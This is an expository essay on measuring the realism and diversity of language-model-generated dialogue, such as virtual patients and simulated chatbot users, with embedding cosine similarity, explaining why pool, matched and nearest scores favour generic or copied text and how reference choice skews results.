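# Scoring the realism and diversity of generated dialogue with embedding similarity

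## Generated dialogue and the two properties being scored

Generated dialogue is conversation that a language model writes, usually while playing the part of a person, such as a patient with a cough, a customer who wants a refund, or a teenager confiding in a chatbot. Researchers produce it where human conversation is private, expensive or risky to collect. They then need to know whether it resembles what people say and whether it varies as much as people do. These properties are usually called realism and diversity. Reading thousands of conversations takes time, so many researchers score both properties automatically. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the scores are calculated from the angles and distances between the lists.

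### Simulated patients and simulated users

Medical schools have long used actors who play patients, known as standardized or simulated patients, to teach interviewing. Good programmes are expensive to set up and run. A virtual patient, a program that plays the same part, is cheaper and available at any hour. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, built 44 virtual patients with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They started from transcripts of medical students interviewing resident doctors who were acting as patients. From each transcript they filled in an "illness script", a form covering the main complaint, symptoms, medicines, habits and so on, and instructed the model to play that patient. They then asked the model the student's original questions one by one, so every generated reply is paired with a human reply to the same question.

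Practice with simulated patients can help. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for palliative care training, cites prospective and randomized studies that found measurable benefits for clinical decision-making. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) cites earlier randomized trials in which virtual patients improved clinical reasoning about as much as human actors did, although the gains depended heavily on the teaching around the software. But trainees adapt to whatever patients they get, so practicing with only one type prepares them for only some of the people they will see. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomized study of more than 90 novice counselors, the simulated patients were designed to resist advice. Some trainees welcomed this, but one found the patient "in a loop" of refusal and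 remarked that most real people just lie. Trainees in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) had the opposite complaint. Their patients were mostly motivated and ready for change, and the trainees wanted more resistance and ambivalence.

In safety testing, the language model plays the user, and researchers examine the chatbot it talks to. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts. It simulates these users because a scripted conversation cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies, while people who pretend to be users are expensive, hard to scale and raise ethical questions. Its simulator works from 100 personas that vary in suicide risk, history, openness and other traits. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis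 and insecure attachment, with six conversational intents, such as seeking permission for a risky act. Each of the resulting 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

A simulated user who behaves unlike real people can hide the failures that a chatbot test is meant to find. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users aged 13 to 17 and copied each conversation when the chatbot set a limit. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy and pushed back in another. When the chatbot's instructions did not say that the user was a teenager, pushing back raised the rate of failures on diagnosis, medication and substance-misuse boundaries by 10 to 12 percentage points, in more than 80% of the chatbots. A test in which simulated teenagers always accepted the limit would have missed this. Language models tend to be agreeable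 in this way. The early simulated users of Belli and colleagues wrote grammatical messages several paragraphs long and thanked the chatbot profusely. *DIAL* (2025) reports that simulators without further training on real conversations produced "unrealistically compliant users" and significantly lower issue rates than real sessions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the distortion by having 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks, with the same AI agent serving all of them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The researchers call the simulated condition an "easy mode" because the simulated customers volunteered complete information at the start and stayed polite through the agent's mistakes. With four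 models trained specially to imitate people, the agent's success rates fell below the human figure, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. They also found that simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, a problem that an average over all users would hide.

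### Encoder, embedding, cosine similarity and centroid

An encoder is a model that turns a text, whether one word or a whole transcript, into a list of numbers of fixed length. That list is the text's embedding. Training arranges matters so that texts with related meanings or uses tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. Encoders in common use produce hundreds of numbers per text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives three patient replies these embeddings:

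| Reply | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: "Um, yeah, like three days now." | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B: "It started three days ago." | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C: "No, no fever." | (0, 1) |

Each pair of numbers is an arrow from the origin of a graph. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For embeddings u and v,

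cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions affect the result. All three arrows above have length 1, so the bottom line is 1. The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for A and B, 0.80 for A and C, and 0.60 for B and C.

The centroid of a set of embeddings is their entry-by-entry average, which here is (0.47, 0.80). The straight-line distances from the centroid to replies A, B and C are 0.13, 0.39 and 0.51, which average 0.34. If the three replies were identical, they would all lie at the centroid and the average distance would be zero.

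Researchers score realism by the cosine similarity between embeddings of generated and human replies, and often score diversity by the embeddings' distances from their centroid. In the example, if A is the human reply and B the generated one, the realism score is 0.96, even though one speaker hesitates and the other sounds like a medical record. These numbers are invented, so experiments are needed to show how much real encoders miss such differences.

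### Four senses of "realistic"

The weakest claim people make when they call dialogue realistic is that a person could have said it. Evaluators check this by showing people the text and asking them. The 27 clinicians who rated simulated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% of the 488 exchanges clearly artificial. Because each rating covers a single exchange, these ratings don't show whether the 30 simulated users all sound alike.

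Personal fidelity is a stricter standard, requiring that this particular person would have said this at this point. Testing it requires a record of the person for comparison. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues approximate this standard with a paired design, in which the virtual patient and the human patient share a medical history and answer the same questions.

Population resemblance means that a set of dialogues has the same mix of behaviour as a population's dialogues. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They collected 1,000 dialogues between real users and chatbots, set simulated users the same tasks, and compared the two sets on eight dimensions, including the user's intent, feedback, emotion, message length and errors. They argue that people who judge dialogues singly may miss patterns that appear only across many. Anyone who claims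 population resemblance has to say which population. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues use doctors acting as patients as their human reference, and Zhou and colleagues use crowd workers acting as customers. Real patients and customers may talk differently.

The remaining sense is indistinguishability, the criterion of the Turing test, where a judge cannot tell generated text from human text. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues gave 50 psychology undergraduates ten dialogue items with human patients and ten with virtual ones. The students correctly identified only 42% of the virtual patients, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers count this as a pass. But the students identified 81.2% of the human patients, which suggests a habit of answering "human" when in doubt, and their overall accuracy was above chance. Half of them had received a short hint that computers write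 more formally, avoid "um" and "ah" and seldom repeat words. That half identified 51.7% of the virtual patients, against 32.2% for the others. Since the hint changed the results on identical text, indistinguishability depends on the judge and what the judge knows.

Some hard cases satisfy only some of the four. One example is a set of 1,000 copies of a sentence that a real patient once spoke. Every copy is plausible, and a judge who sees only one will call it human. But the set does not resemble any population, and the sentence is the wrong thing for the patient to say in nearly every conversation where it appears.

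If the real replies of 100 patients are redistributed among them at random, population resemblance is perfect because the sentences are the same, but a lifelong smoker may deny ever having smoked. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a shopper simulator can make a subtler version of this error. It can reproduce the overall mix of decision states while assigning them wrongly among buyers and among non-buyers, because the two errors cancel in the total. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) found a related effect in simulated office routines. On all 13 of its distributional measures, the simulations were closer to reality when the researchers pooled everyone's data than when they compared person by person.

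A third case is the fluent patient who never hesitates. Each reply is plausible and gives the same information as the patient in the script would have. But people in the same role do hesitate, and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* that all ten language models they tested used fewer interjections than the human patients. No real clinic has only patients this fluent, and a judge who knows to listen for "um" will pick them out. The undergraduates also mistook roughly a fifth of the human dialogues for machine-written ones, so human dialogue can fail the judge too.

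Scores for working simulators show the same split. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) rate simulators on naturalness (roughly indistinguishability), mimicry (personal fidelity) and coverage (population resemblance). With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the underlying model, the PPol method scored 0.89 on one naturalness measure, against 0.57 for their own method, CUE. When a language-model judge compared each simulated user with the particular person being simulated, PPol scored 0.05 and CUE 0.38. Some of this was to be expected, because PPol receives only the task, with no information about the person, and its developers tuned it on the same features that the naturalness measure counts.

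A second mimicry measure compares texts using embeddings from an authorship encoder. On that measure PPol scored 0.29 and CUE 0.27, even though only CUE had access to the person's own conversation. When Kantharuban and Mueller gave CUE sessions from the wrong people, the judge's score fell from 0.38 to 0.21, while the embedding score fell only from 0.27 to 0.20. Much of the embedding score therefore seems to come from sounding like customers in general, and a smaller part from sounding like the particular customer.

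A simulator that does well in these senses may still be a poor evaluation tool. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested whether the realism of simulated search engine users predicts their agreement with a trusted evaluator about which search systems are better. The strongest realism measure accounted for at most 56% of the variation in agreement on one dataset and 18% across datasets, and a common "human-likeness" check had a pooled correlation of 0.09, close to zero. Kantharuban and Mueller likewise treat agreement in outcomes as something to measure separately from resemblance in text.

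### Variety, balance and disparity

The word "diversity" is used at least as loosely. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed some 300 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. They organize these measures using a scheme that Stirling published in 2007 after comparing how ecology, economics and other fields use the term. The scheme assumes that items fall into categories, as animals fall into species, and it divides diversity into three components.

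Variety is the number of categories, so a community with 20 species has more variety than one with 10. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over the categories. Three species with 100 animals each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Five bird species and five insect species are more disparate than ten insect species.

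The diversity of patients can also be divided into variety, balance and disparity. The full collection from which Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues picked their 44 transcripts covers five kinds of case, so its variety at that level is five. Its balance is poor, since 78.7% of the transcripts are respiratory and 0.4% dermatological. The 44 transcripts are all respiratory, so their variety at the same level is one. Disparity depends on which conditions are present. A cough, a rash and a twisted knee differ more from one another than a cough, a wheeze and a sore throat do.

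*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same three components for embedding-based measures. These measures use only the vectors, without category labels, so a single number has to reflect all three components. In the paper's benchmark, the most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs, performed worse than several alternatives on each component.

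Texts also differ along more than one dimension, and content and style matter most for dialogue. Content is what a speaker conveys, and style is how they convey it, including length, politeness, hesitation, spelling and the habit of answering in full sentences. A language model given 44 illness scripts will produce 44 sets of symptoms, but possibly all in the same voice. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) scores the two dimensions separately, in simulated conversations and in a human reference set, and finds content similarity between speakers substantially lower than style similarity in every simulated set. The two figures come from different representations of the text, so the gap alone does not prove that the speakers share a style, but it does show that one set of conversations can score as more diverse on one dimension than on the other. Which dimension an embedding-based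 score picks up depends on what the encoder's training made it sensitive to.

The unit of measurement can also change the result. In *SafeTalkCoach*, Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) generated conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health and compared several methods, using one minus the average cosine between dialogues as the diversity score. The crudest method, which asks a model for several dialogues in one prompt, scored highest at 0.41, against 0.30 for the researchers' own system. When the researchers read the dialogues, they found that those from the crudest method differed superficially in their discussion points but followed nearly identical patterns of interaction. A language-model judge that compared sets for range of situations, parental strategy and course of conversation preferred the researchers' system to this and two other baselines in 87% to 100% of comparisons.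 That margin may overstate the system's advantage, because the judge's criteria match what the researchers designed it to vary, but they found the similar interaction patterns by reading the dialogues, independently of the judge.

### Why more diversity is not always more realistic

People who test dialogue systems want diverse simulated users because different users expose different faults. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) measures the diversity of the simulated users' utterances, which it calls a "second-best approach". The direct test would be to build a faulty interview system and count how many of its faults the users expose.

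Generated dialogue can be so diverse that it no longer resembles real dialogue. Liu and colleagues computed a standard index of lexical richness, which rises as speakers repeat themselves less, and obtained 59 for real chatbot users. Six simulators that relied on prompting alone scored between 112 and 153. Real people reuse their words. A patient who faces a list of routine questions answers "no", "no" and "no, nothing like that", so a virtual patient who finds a new phrase each time is more diverse but less realistic. Dialogue can also vary too little. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, scored 21 on the same index. A realistic set should therefore match a target level of diversity, which only a human reference can supply. A score that treats more diversity as always better can't show when a set has exceeded that level.

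Test designers sometimes depart from that level on purpose. For the personas of Belli and colleagues, clinicians set the shares of high, medium and low suicide risk at 30% each and kept 10% without risk as a control group. These shares don't resemble any ordinary population of chatbot users, but they make sense for a safety test because a sample in natural proportions would contain too few people in danger to test anything.

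Embedding scores alone do not capture these distinctions, but researchers often treat them as conclusive. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each generated reply and its human counterpart, obtained 0.871, and concluded that the dialogues closely resembled real patients' responses, "without requiring expert review". *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.827 between its own dialogues, against 0.921 for a simpler method. It interprets the lower figure as a sign of diversity and describes the dialogues' wider spread of topics as making the content more realistic. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) measures how far generated medical conversations lie from their centroid and compares the result with 603 real doctor-patient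 exchanges.

Whichever of these readings is used, embedding-based scoring assumes that cosines and distances between embeddings can stand in for realism and diversity. That is true only if a high cosine to human replies tracks plausibility, personal fidelity, population resemblance or indistinguishability, and a wide spread around the centroid tracks variety, balance or disparity in content, style or both.

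## Scoring realism by cosine similarity to real utterances

A similarity-to-real score is any realism score computed from cosines between generated text and reference utterances, which are things people said. Three common versions differ in which reference utterances they compare each generated utterance with.

In the formulas below, g₁ to gₙ are the embeddings of n generated utterances, and r₁ to r_N are the embeddings of N reference utterances. Every embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, g · r.

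### Matched, pool and nearest scores

The matched score compares each generated utterance with what a person said in the same context:

matched = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the human reply to the question that gᵢ answers. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues computed the matched score over 1,095 pairs of patient replies in their comparison of ten language models. The score compares each generated reply with what one speaker said at one point, so it approximates fidelity to that person. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) uses it for simulated users of an academic search engine. Each simulator sees a session with the last query removed and proposes ten candidates for it, and the score averages the cosine between each candidate and the query the person typed. The benchmark then maps this average onto a range from 0 to 1, so its figures are not directly comparable with raw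 cosines.

Kantharuban and Mueller turn the matched cosine into a yes-or-no test. They join all of a user's turns into one text and embed it with an encoder that captures writing style. They set a threshold using only human text, halfway between the average cosine of two stretches of the same dialogue and that of two dialogues from different sessions. The score is the share of simulated users whose cosine with the matching human reaches the threshold. This score is easier to interpret than an average cosine because the threshold marks roughly where two human texts start to look like one author's.

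The pool score compares every generated utterance with every reference utterance and averages the lot:

pool = (1/nN) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ · rⱼ

An unpaired score is meant to measure how closely generated dialogue as a whole resembles human dialogue. Researchers can use it when they have a body of human dialogue but no record of what a person said in each generated situation. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind to compare 256 recorded interviews from a hospital cardiology department with up to 9,714 synthetic ones, treating each whole dialogue as one text.

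The nearest score keeps only the best match for each generated utterance:

nearest = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ gᵢ · rⱼ

Cosine similarity to real utterances approximates plausibility, because an utterance close to one somebody has said is one a person could say. The formula is also used outside dialogue research. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) applies it to synthetic data for fraud detection and reports more than 93% similarity to the original data, compared with 63% to 73% similarity to other clusters of data. For dialogue, Kantharuban and Mueller use a related two-way measure, based on the distance from each simulated session to the nearest human one and from each human session to the nearest simulated one.

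None of the three is a good proxy for whether a judge can tell generated utterances from human ones, because the judge can use any cue in the text, including ones that barely change its embedding.

### Why the pool score favours generic text

The pool score has a simple algebraic form, and its main weakness follows from it. Take one generated text with embedding g and average its cosines with all N reference utterances. Because g appears in every term, it can come outside the sum:

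(1/N) Σⱼ g · rⱼ = g · (1/N) Σⱼ rⱼ = g · m

where m is the centroid of the reference utterances. The N comparisons therefore amount to one comparison, with the centroid. The dot product of m with an arrow of length 1 is largest when the arrow points the same way as m, and it then equals |m|, the length of the centroid. No text can score higher than that.

Now score the human utterances in the same way. Their average is

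(1/N) Σₖ rₖ · m = m · m = |m|²

Human utterances average |m|², which is less than the best possible score of |m|, because the centroid of unit-length embeddings is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If |m| is 0.5, a text whose embedding points in the same direction as the centroid scores 0.50, and human utterances average 0.25. Excluding each utterance's match with itself lowers that average slightly, to 0.247 in a pool of 256.

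The three replies in the earlier table show the same thing on a small scale if we treat all three as human. Their centroid, (0.47, 0.80), has length 0.93. The replies score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80 against the pool, an average of 0.86, while a text whose embedding points in the centroid's direction would score 0.93. "No, no fever." scores lowest only because the other two patients were talking about how long they had been ill.

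The encoder determines whether any sentence lies exactly along the centroid. But a vague remark that would fit almost anywhere in a consultation, such as "I've just not been feeling right lately", is likely to come closer to it than a specific one, even though much of what patients say is specific.

By the same algebra, the pool score of a whole generated set is m_g · m, where m_g is the centroid of the generated texts. Two sets with the same centroid therefore get the same score, even if their texts are spread around it differently. Generated texts that differ more from one another have a shorter centroid, which lowers the score if the centroid's direction stays the same. A generator that reproduced the human mix exactly would have m_g equal to m and would score |m|², or 0.25 in the example, while one that repeated the most generic text a thousand times would score 0.50. The score is supposed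 to track resemblance to the human population, but it is highest when every generated text is the most generic one.

Li and colleagues report pool scores of 0.9240 for 256 synthetic dialogues, 0.9237 for 1,024 and 0.9244 for all 9,714. The scores would be this stable whether the dialogues were good or bad, because the smaller sets are samples from the full one, and the centroid of a few hundred randomly chosen dialogues is already close to the centroid of all of them. The stability therefore doesn't support their inference that quality does not degrade with scale.

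The height of the score is hard to interpret too, because Li and colleagues don't report how similar the real dialogues are to one another. The pool score cannot exceed |m|, so |m| is at least 0.924 and the average cosine between human dialogues, |m|², is at least 0.85. It could be 0.86 or 0.95, so we can't tell whether the synthetic dialogues are more or less similar to the real ones than the real ones are to each other. Three clinical experts rated 50 dialogues of each kind on four qualities, using a ten-point scale. They gave the real dialogues between 9.67 and 10 and the synthetic ones between 7.51 and 8.49. The synthetic dialogues were also more uniform in length, averaging about 42 turns with a standard deviation near 4, against 34 turns and a standard deviation of 12 for the real ones.

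### Copying

A generated utterance that repeats a reference utterance word for word has a cosine of 1 with it, so a generator that has memorized the references gets a perfect nearest score of 1.0. A set of 1,000 copies of one reference utterance also scores 1.0, because each copy has a perfect match and the score doesn't depend on whether the other references have one. Any large pool of patients' replies contains "No", so a virtual patient who answers "No" to every question also scores 1.0, even without deliberate copying.

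Adding a reference utterance to the pool can raise a generated utterance's best match but never lower it, so the nearest score tends to climb as the pool grows, even when the generated text stays the same. Two nearest scores are comparable only if their pools have the same size and come from the same source. Scoring new human utterances, from people outside the pool, against the same references provides a useful baseline. These utterances will usually score below 1, because people seldom repeat each other exactly except in short replies. Generated text that scores well above them suggests copying.

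Kantharuban and Mueller use a two-way score that penalizes a generator for repeating one session. They add the average distance from each human session to its nearest simulated session and the average distance from each simulated session to its nearest human session. They divide the sum by twice the average distance between human sessions and subtract the result from 1. With 1,000 copies of one session, most human sessions have no close simulated neighbour, so the first average is large and the score drops. But a generator that reproduced the entire reference set would still score 1, because both averages would be zero.

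The only real protection is to keep the references away from the generator. Kantharuban and Mueller did this with RealUserSim, a rival method that builds a profile of a user from a conversation and normally adds examples of that user's messages. When the method had to replay a particular person, they left out the examples because they were the replies it was supposed to predict.

Copying inflates matched scores too, as Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) show in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* They asked three language models to continue Chinese conversations in character, with different prompts. They measured similarity to five expert replies written for the same context, combining average cosine with four measures of shared words. They measured quality separately, with a model trained to judge whether a reply was logical, interesting, colloquial and true to the character.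 One prompt repeated the context to be continued five times, each time with an expert's reply. With GPT-3.5, this gave the highest similarity of six set-ups, 0.286, and the lowest quality, 0.094. Plain instructions without examples gave the lowest similarity, 0.228, and a quality of 0.191. The model Ernie also reached its highest similarity and its lowest quality when it saw expert replies to the same context. When the researchers added so many examples that the expert replies began to repeat, the models copied them outright.

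A simulator can also copy from the conversation. People who search often retype their last query with a small change, so a simulator that mostly repeats that query produces something close to the next one. Kruff and colleagues found that rule-based simulators scored high on cosine similarity for this reason, although their ten candidates hardly differed from one another. Their proposed score counts only candidates whose cosine with the true query is at least 0.7 and gives more credit to those near the top of the list. It then multiplies the total by one minus the average word overlap among the ten, so a simulator that offers ten versions of the same query loses most of its credit.

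### Many valid replies

The matched score treats the recorded reply as the only right answer, but in conversation there are usually many. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The recorded reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while a program's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words and mean opposite things, so the program's reply will score low in any comparison with the recorded one.

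The matched score still favors generic text, though less strongly. Suppose a doctor asks what makes the cough worse. Half of all patients would say cold air and half would say climbing stairs, and the two answers have a cosine of 0.5. If the study recorded one patient at random, a second patient answering the same question scores 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.75. A blended reply whose embedding lies midway between the two, something like "the cold or the stairs, a bit of both", scores 0.87 every time. On average, a reply's matched score is its dot product with the centroid of everything people might have said in that context, so replies near the middle of that range score best. A simulator tuned to raise its matched score will therefore learn to blend the likely answers when it lacks the facts.

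A low matched score is weaker evidence of a mistake when the context allows many valid replies, as with an open question like "How are you coping?" If a patient's script says the cough began three days ago, "When did it start?" has few valid replies, so a low score probably indicates a mistake. Liu and colleagues suspected that comparison with a recorded reply would work better for narrow tasks, where the program only has to put a given message into words, but they did not test this.

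Cosine similarity to real utterances is an even less reliable measure of realism when the conversation is interactive. Researchers often replay a real user's session with a new chatbot, which says different things from the old one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, point out that the original session therefore cannot specify the correct reply at every turn. A faithful simulated user keeps the original person's goals and limits while responding to what the new chatbot did. If the new chatbot has already fixed the fault the person complained about, repeating the complaint would be wrong but would still get a high cosine similarity. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving every model the questions the clinician asked in the original conversation, but this means the clinician never reacts to what the virtual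 patient says.

One remedy is to collect several human replies per context, as Pu and colleagues did with their five expert-written ones. Averaging similarity over the five makes the score depend less on any one reply, but still favours a generated reply near the middle of the five. Taking the best match would favour a reply that resembles one particular person's, but would also reward copying. Another remedy is to drop the recorded reply. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) has a language model judge each simulated message as a possible next turn. The judge is not shown what the person wrote, and its instructions say that several messages may be valid. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) takes a middle course, using a language-model judge to compare the generated reply with the human one point by point. The judge gives credit for the share of the human's points that the reply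 covers and, unlike cosine similarity, applies a penalty for unsupported additions or "generic commentary".

### From similarity to realism

The inference from a high score to a realistic dialogue needs three premises:

1. A high cosine means that two texts are alike in the ways that make conversation realistic.
2. The higher the score, the more realistic the text.
3. The people who produced the reference utterances talk like the people whom the generated dialogue is supposed to represent.

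The best argument for scoring realism by similarity to real utterances is that a realistic reply must be relevant. A patient who answers a question about a cough by complaining about the parking is unconvincing, whatever the style, and embeddings are good at catching changes of subject. Liu and colleagues, who tested early embedding scores, described them as measures of "topicality", meaning how far a reply stays on the subject of the recorded one. But a reply can be on topic and still be unrealistic. In one of their examples, a speaker says they have never felt sadder, and a program replies that it is so happy for them. Human raters gave the reply a low mark, but the embedding scores rated it highly. The researchers think this was probably because "happy" lies near the "welcome" in the recorded reply and both texts use "i" often. A very low score is therefore a reason to look at a reply,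 but a high score rules out only a change of subject.

A higher score means greater realism only up to the level at which human utterances score. Replacing random sentences with sentences on the right subject raises both the score and the realism. Once generated text reaches the human level, however, the score can rise further only if the text becomes more typical than people are, or closer to the references than new human speech would be. The same holds for related measures. All ten models that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared stayed closer to the clinician's preceding question than the human patients did, and the researchers rightly treated the smallest gap from the human figure, not the highest score, as the best result.

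Judging a score by its distance from the score that human utterances get corrects this premise, if that human score is available. For the pool and nearest scores, a researcher can get it by setting aside some of the human utterances and scoring them as if a model had written them. For the matched score, the researcher needs a second person's answer to the same question in the same situation, which most recorded dialogue does not contain. Without that answer, nobody knows how high a faithful simulator should score.

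### Choosing the reference utterances

The score also assumes that the references represent real conversation, and researchers can do more about this before they compute anything. Most medical studies compare generated dialogue with conversations in which actors play the patients. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues explain that privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain, and that simulated patients are realistic and widely used, although not "a perfect gold standard". This is a reasonable defence, especially for software that will replace actors in a classroom. But comparison with actors doesn't support claims about similarity to real patients, such as the one Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues made in their earlier study. Actors have learned a case and have no illness to worry about. If that makes their answers more orderly or forthcoming than real patients' answers,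 a virtual patient with the same fault will score well.

In safety tests of chatbots, it is unclear what the simulated users should resemble. Clinicians rated the realism of the conversations simulated by Belli and colleagues, who warn against drawing conclusions from those ratings. The raters probably know talk therapy best, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. Therapy transcripts would also be poor reference utterances for the same reason. Scoring against them would penalize simulated users for being as blunt as people are with chatbots and reward them for opening up slowly, as if to a therapist.

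Sometimes the mismatch is within the dataset. One of the two tasks set by Kruff and colleagues asks simulators to predict a user's next utterance in a conversation with an assistant. The user turns in those conversations are queries that people typed into a search engine, and a language model wrote the assistant's replies afterwards. The organizers remarked that the simulated utterances were "query-like" and lacked the wordiness of conversation, but a more conversational simulator would have matched the reference queries less closely.

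Cleaning the transcripts also changes the references. Before comparing anything, Li and colleagues removed fillers such as "um", self-corrections, greetings and small talk, and considered removing very short turns with no medical content. This makes sense for a dataset meant to train medical chatbots, but it removes the features in which language models most often differ from people, so fluent generated text ends up closer to the references than to the recordings. Li and colleagues also built their simulated patients from profiles drawn from the same 256 dialogues they used as references. A simulator built this way will match the symptoms and circumstances in those dialogues better than one that has to represent the clinic's next 256 patients.

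A realism claim should therefore say whose utterances served as references. A matched cosine can help support the claim that generated replies are similar to those of actors who played respiratory patients, but a claim of similarity to patients needs references from real patients. It also helps to take the references from the setting where people will use the generated dialogue, to leave in the hesitations, and to use different dialogues for the profiles and the comparison.

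### The case for screening, and the test of 2016

Even someone who rejects all three premises can defend the score as a convenience. It takes very little compute, gives the same number each time for the same text, and can cover thousands more replies than experts have time to read. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues defend their set of measures in this way, as a screening tool that complements expert evaluation. *UXBench Pro* (2026) also gives the score a limited role. It has a simulator continue 150 real conversations from partway through, and measures the semantic similarity between the simulator's messages and what the person went on to write. It reports this score separately from two other measures because similar language does not guarantee faithful behaviour.

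Liu and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores then in use could tell poor replies from good ones. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies of varying quality: a random utterance from elsewhere in the data, one reply chosen by each of three programs, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. After dropping two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest, the researchers correlated the remaining ratings with the automatic scores.

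They tested three embedding scores built from single-word vectors. One averages the word vectors of each reply and takes the cosine similarity between the averages. Greedy matching pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other reply. Vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each position of the word vectors, which gives more weight to unusual words. For comparison, they included scores based on shared words, such as BLEU, borrowed from machine translation. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

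| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu chats |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-2 (shared words and word pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on the Ubuntu data. Disagreement among the raters does not explain this, since the last row shows that they largely agreed about which replies were good. Yet the same embedding scores separated the programs very clearly. On the Ubuntu data, averaged word vectors gave 0.58 to one program and 0.13 to a simpler one, with a margin of error of 0.003. Such a precise difference can reflect something other than quality, and the researchers warned that someone who saw only those figures would be tempted to conclude that the scores had captured quality.

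Liu and colleagues expected the most progress from encoders that represent whole sentences, which the recent studies use. Some early fixes kept the word vectors. *Effective Incorporation of Speaker Information in Utterance Encoding in Dialog* (Zhao and Kawahara, 2019) weights each word by a/(a + p), where p is the word's frequency and a is a constant, because a simple average gives too much weight to common words like "the". It then subtracts the main direction that the sentences share before taking the cosine with the recorded reply. Modern encoders handle word order and context far better than plain or weighted averaging. The generic-text result still holds for them, because it assumes only that embeddings have length 1. A better encoder can change |m|, but human utterances will still average |m|² while the most generic text scores |m|.

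The generated text has also changed. The replies in 2016 included random sentences, which a measure of topic should catch, yet the scores still did badly. Language models now rarely wander off topic, so the remaining differences are mostly in manner, length, emotion and willingness to push back. This leaves less for a score that mainly measures topic to detect. The 2016 volunteers also rated whether a reply was appropriate, not whether it sounded like a person. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting an unchecked similarity score, but weaker evidence about how well today's encoders would agree with people who judge realism.

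Many researchers have since used a language model to make the comparison. *SimulatorArena* (2025) asks GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how closely a simulated user's messages resemble the real user's in writing and interaction style. It also asks the model to pick the real user from a pair of conversations, shown in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. Such a judge can consider style directly, but it can miss differences that people notice. The model that judged the dialogues of Li and colleagues gave the real ones 8.78 to 9.18 and the synthetic ones 8.40 to 9.06, so its scores showed little of the gap that the clinical experts found.

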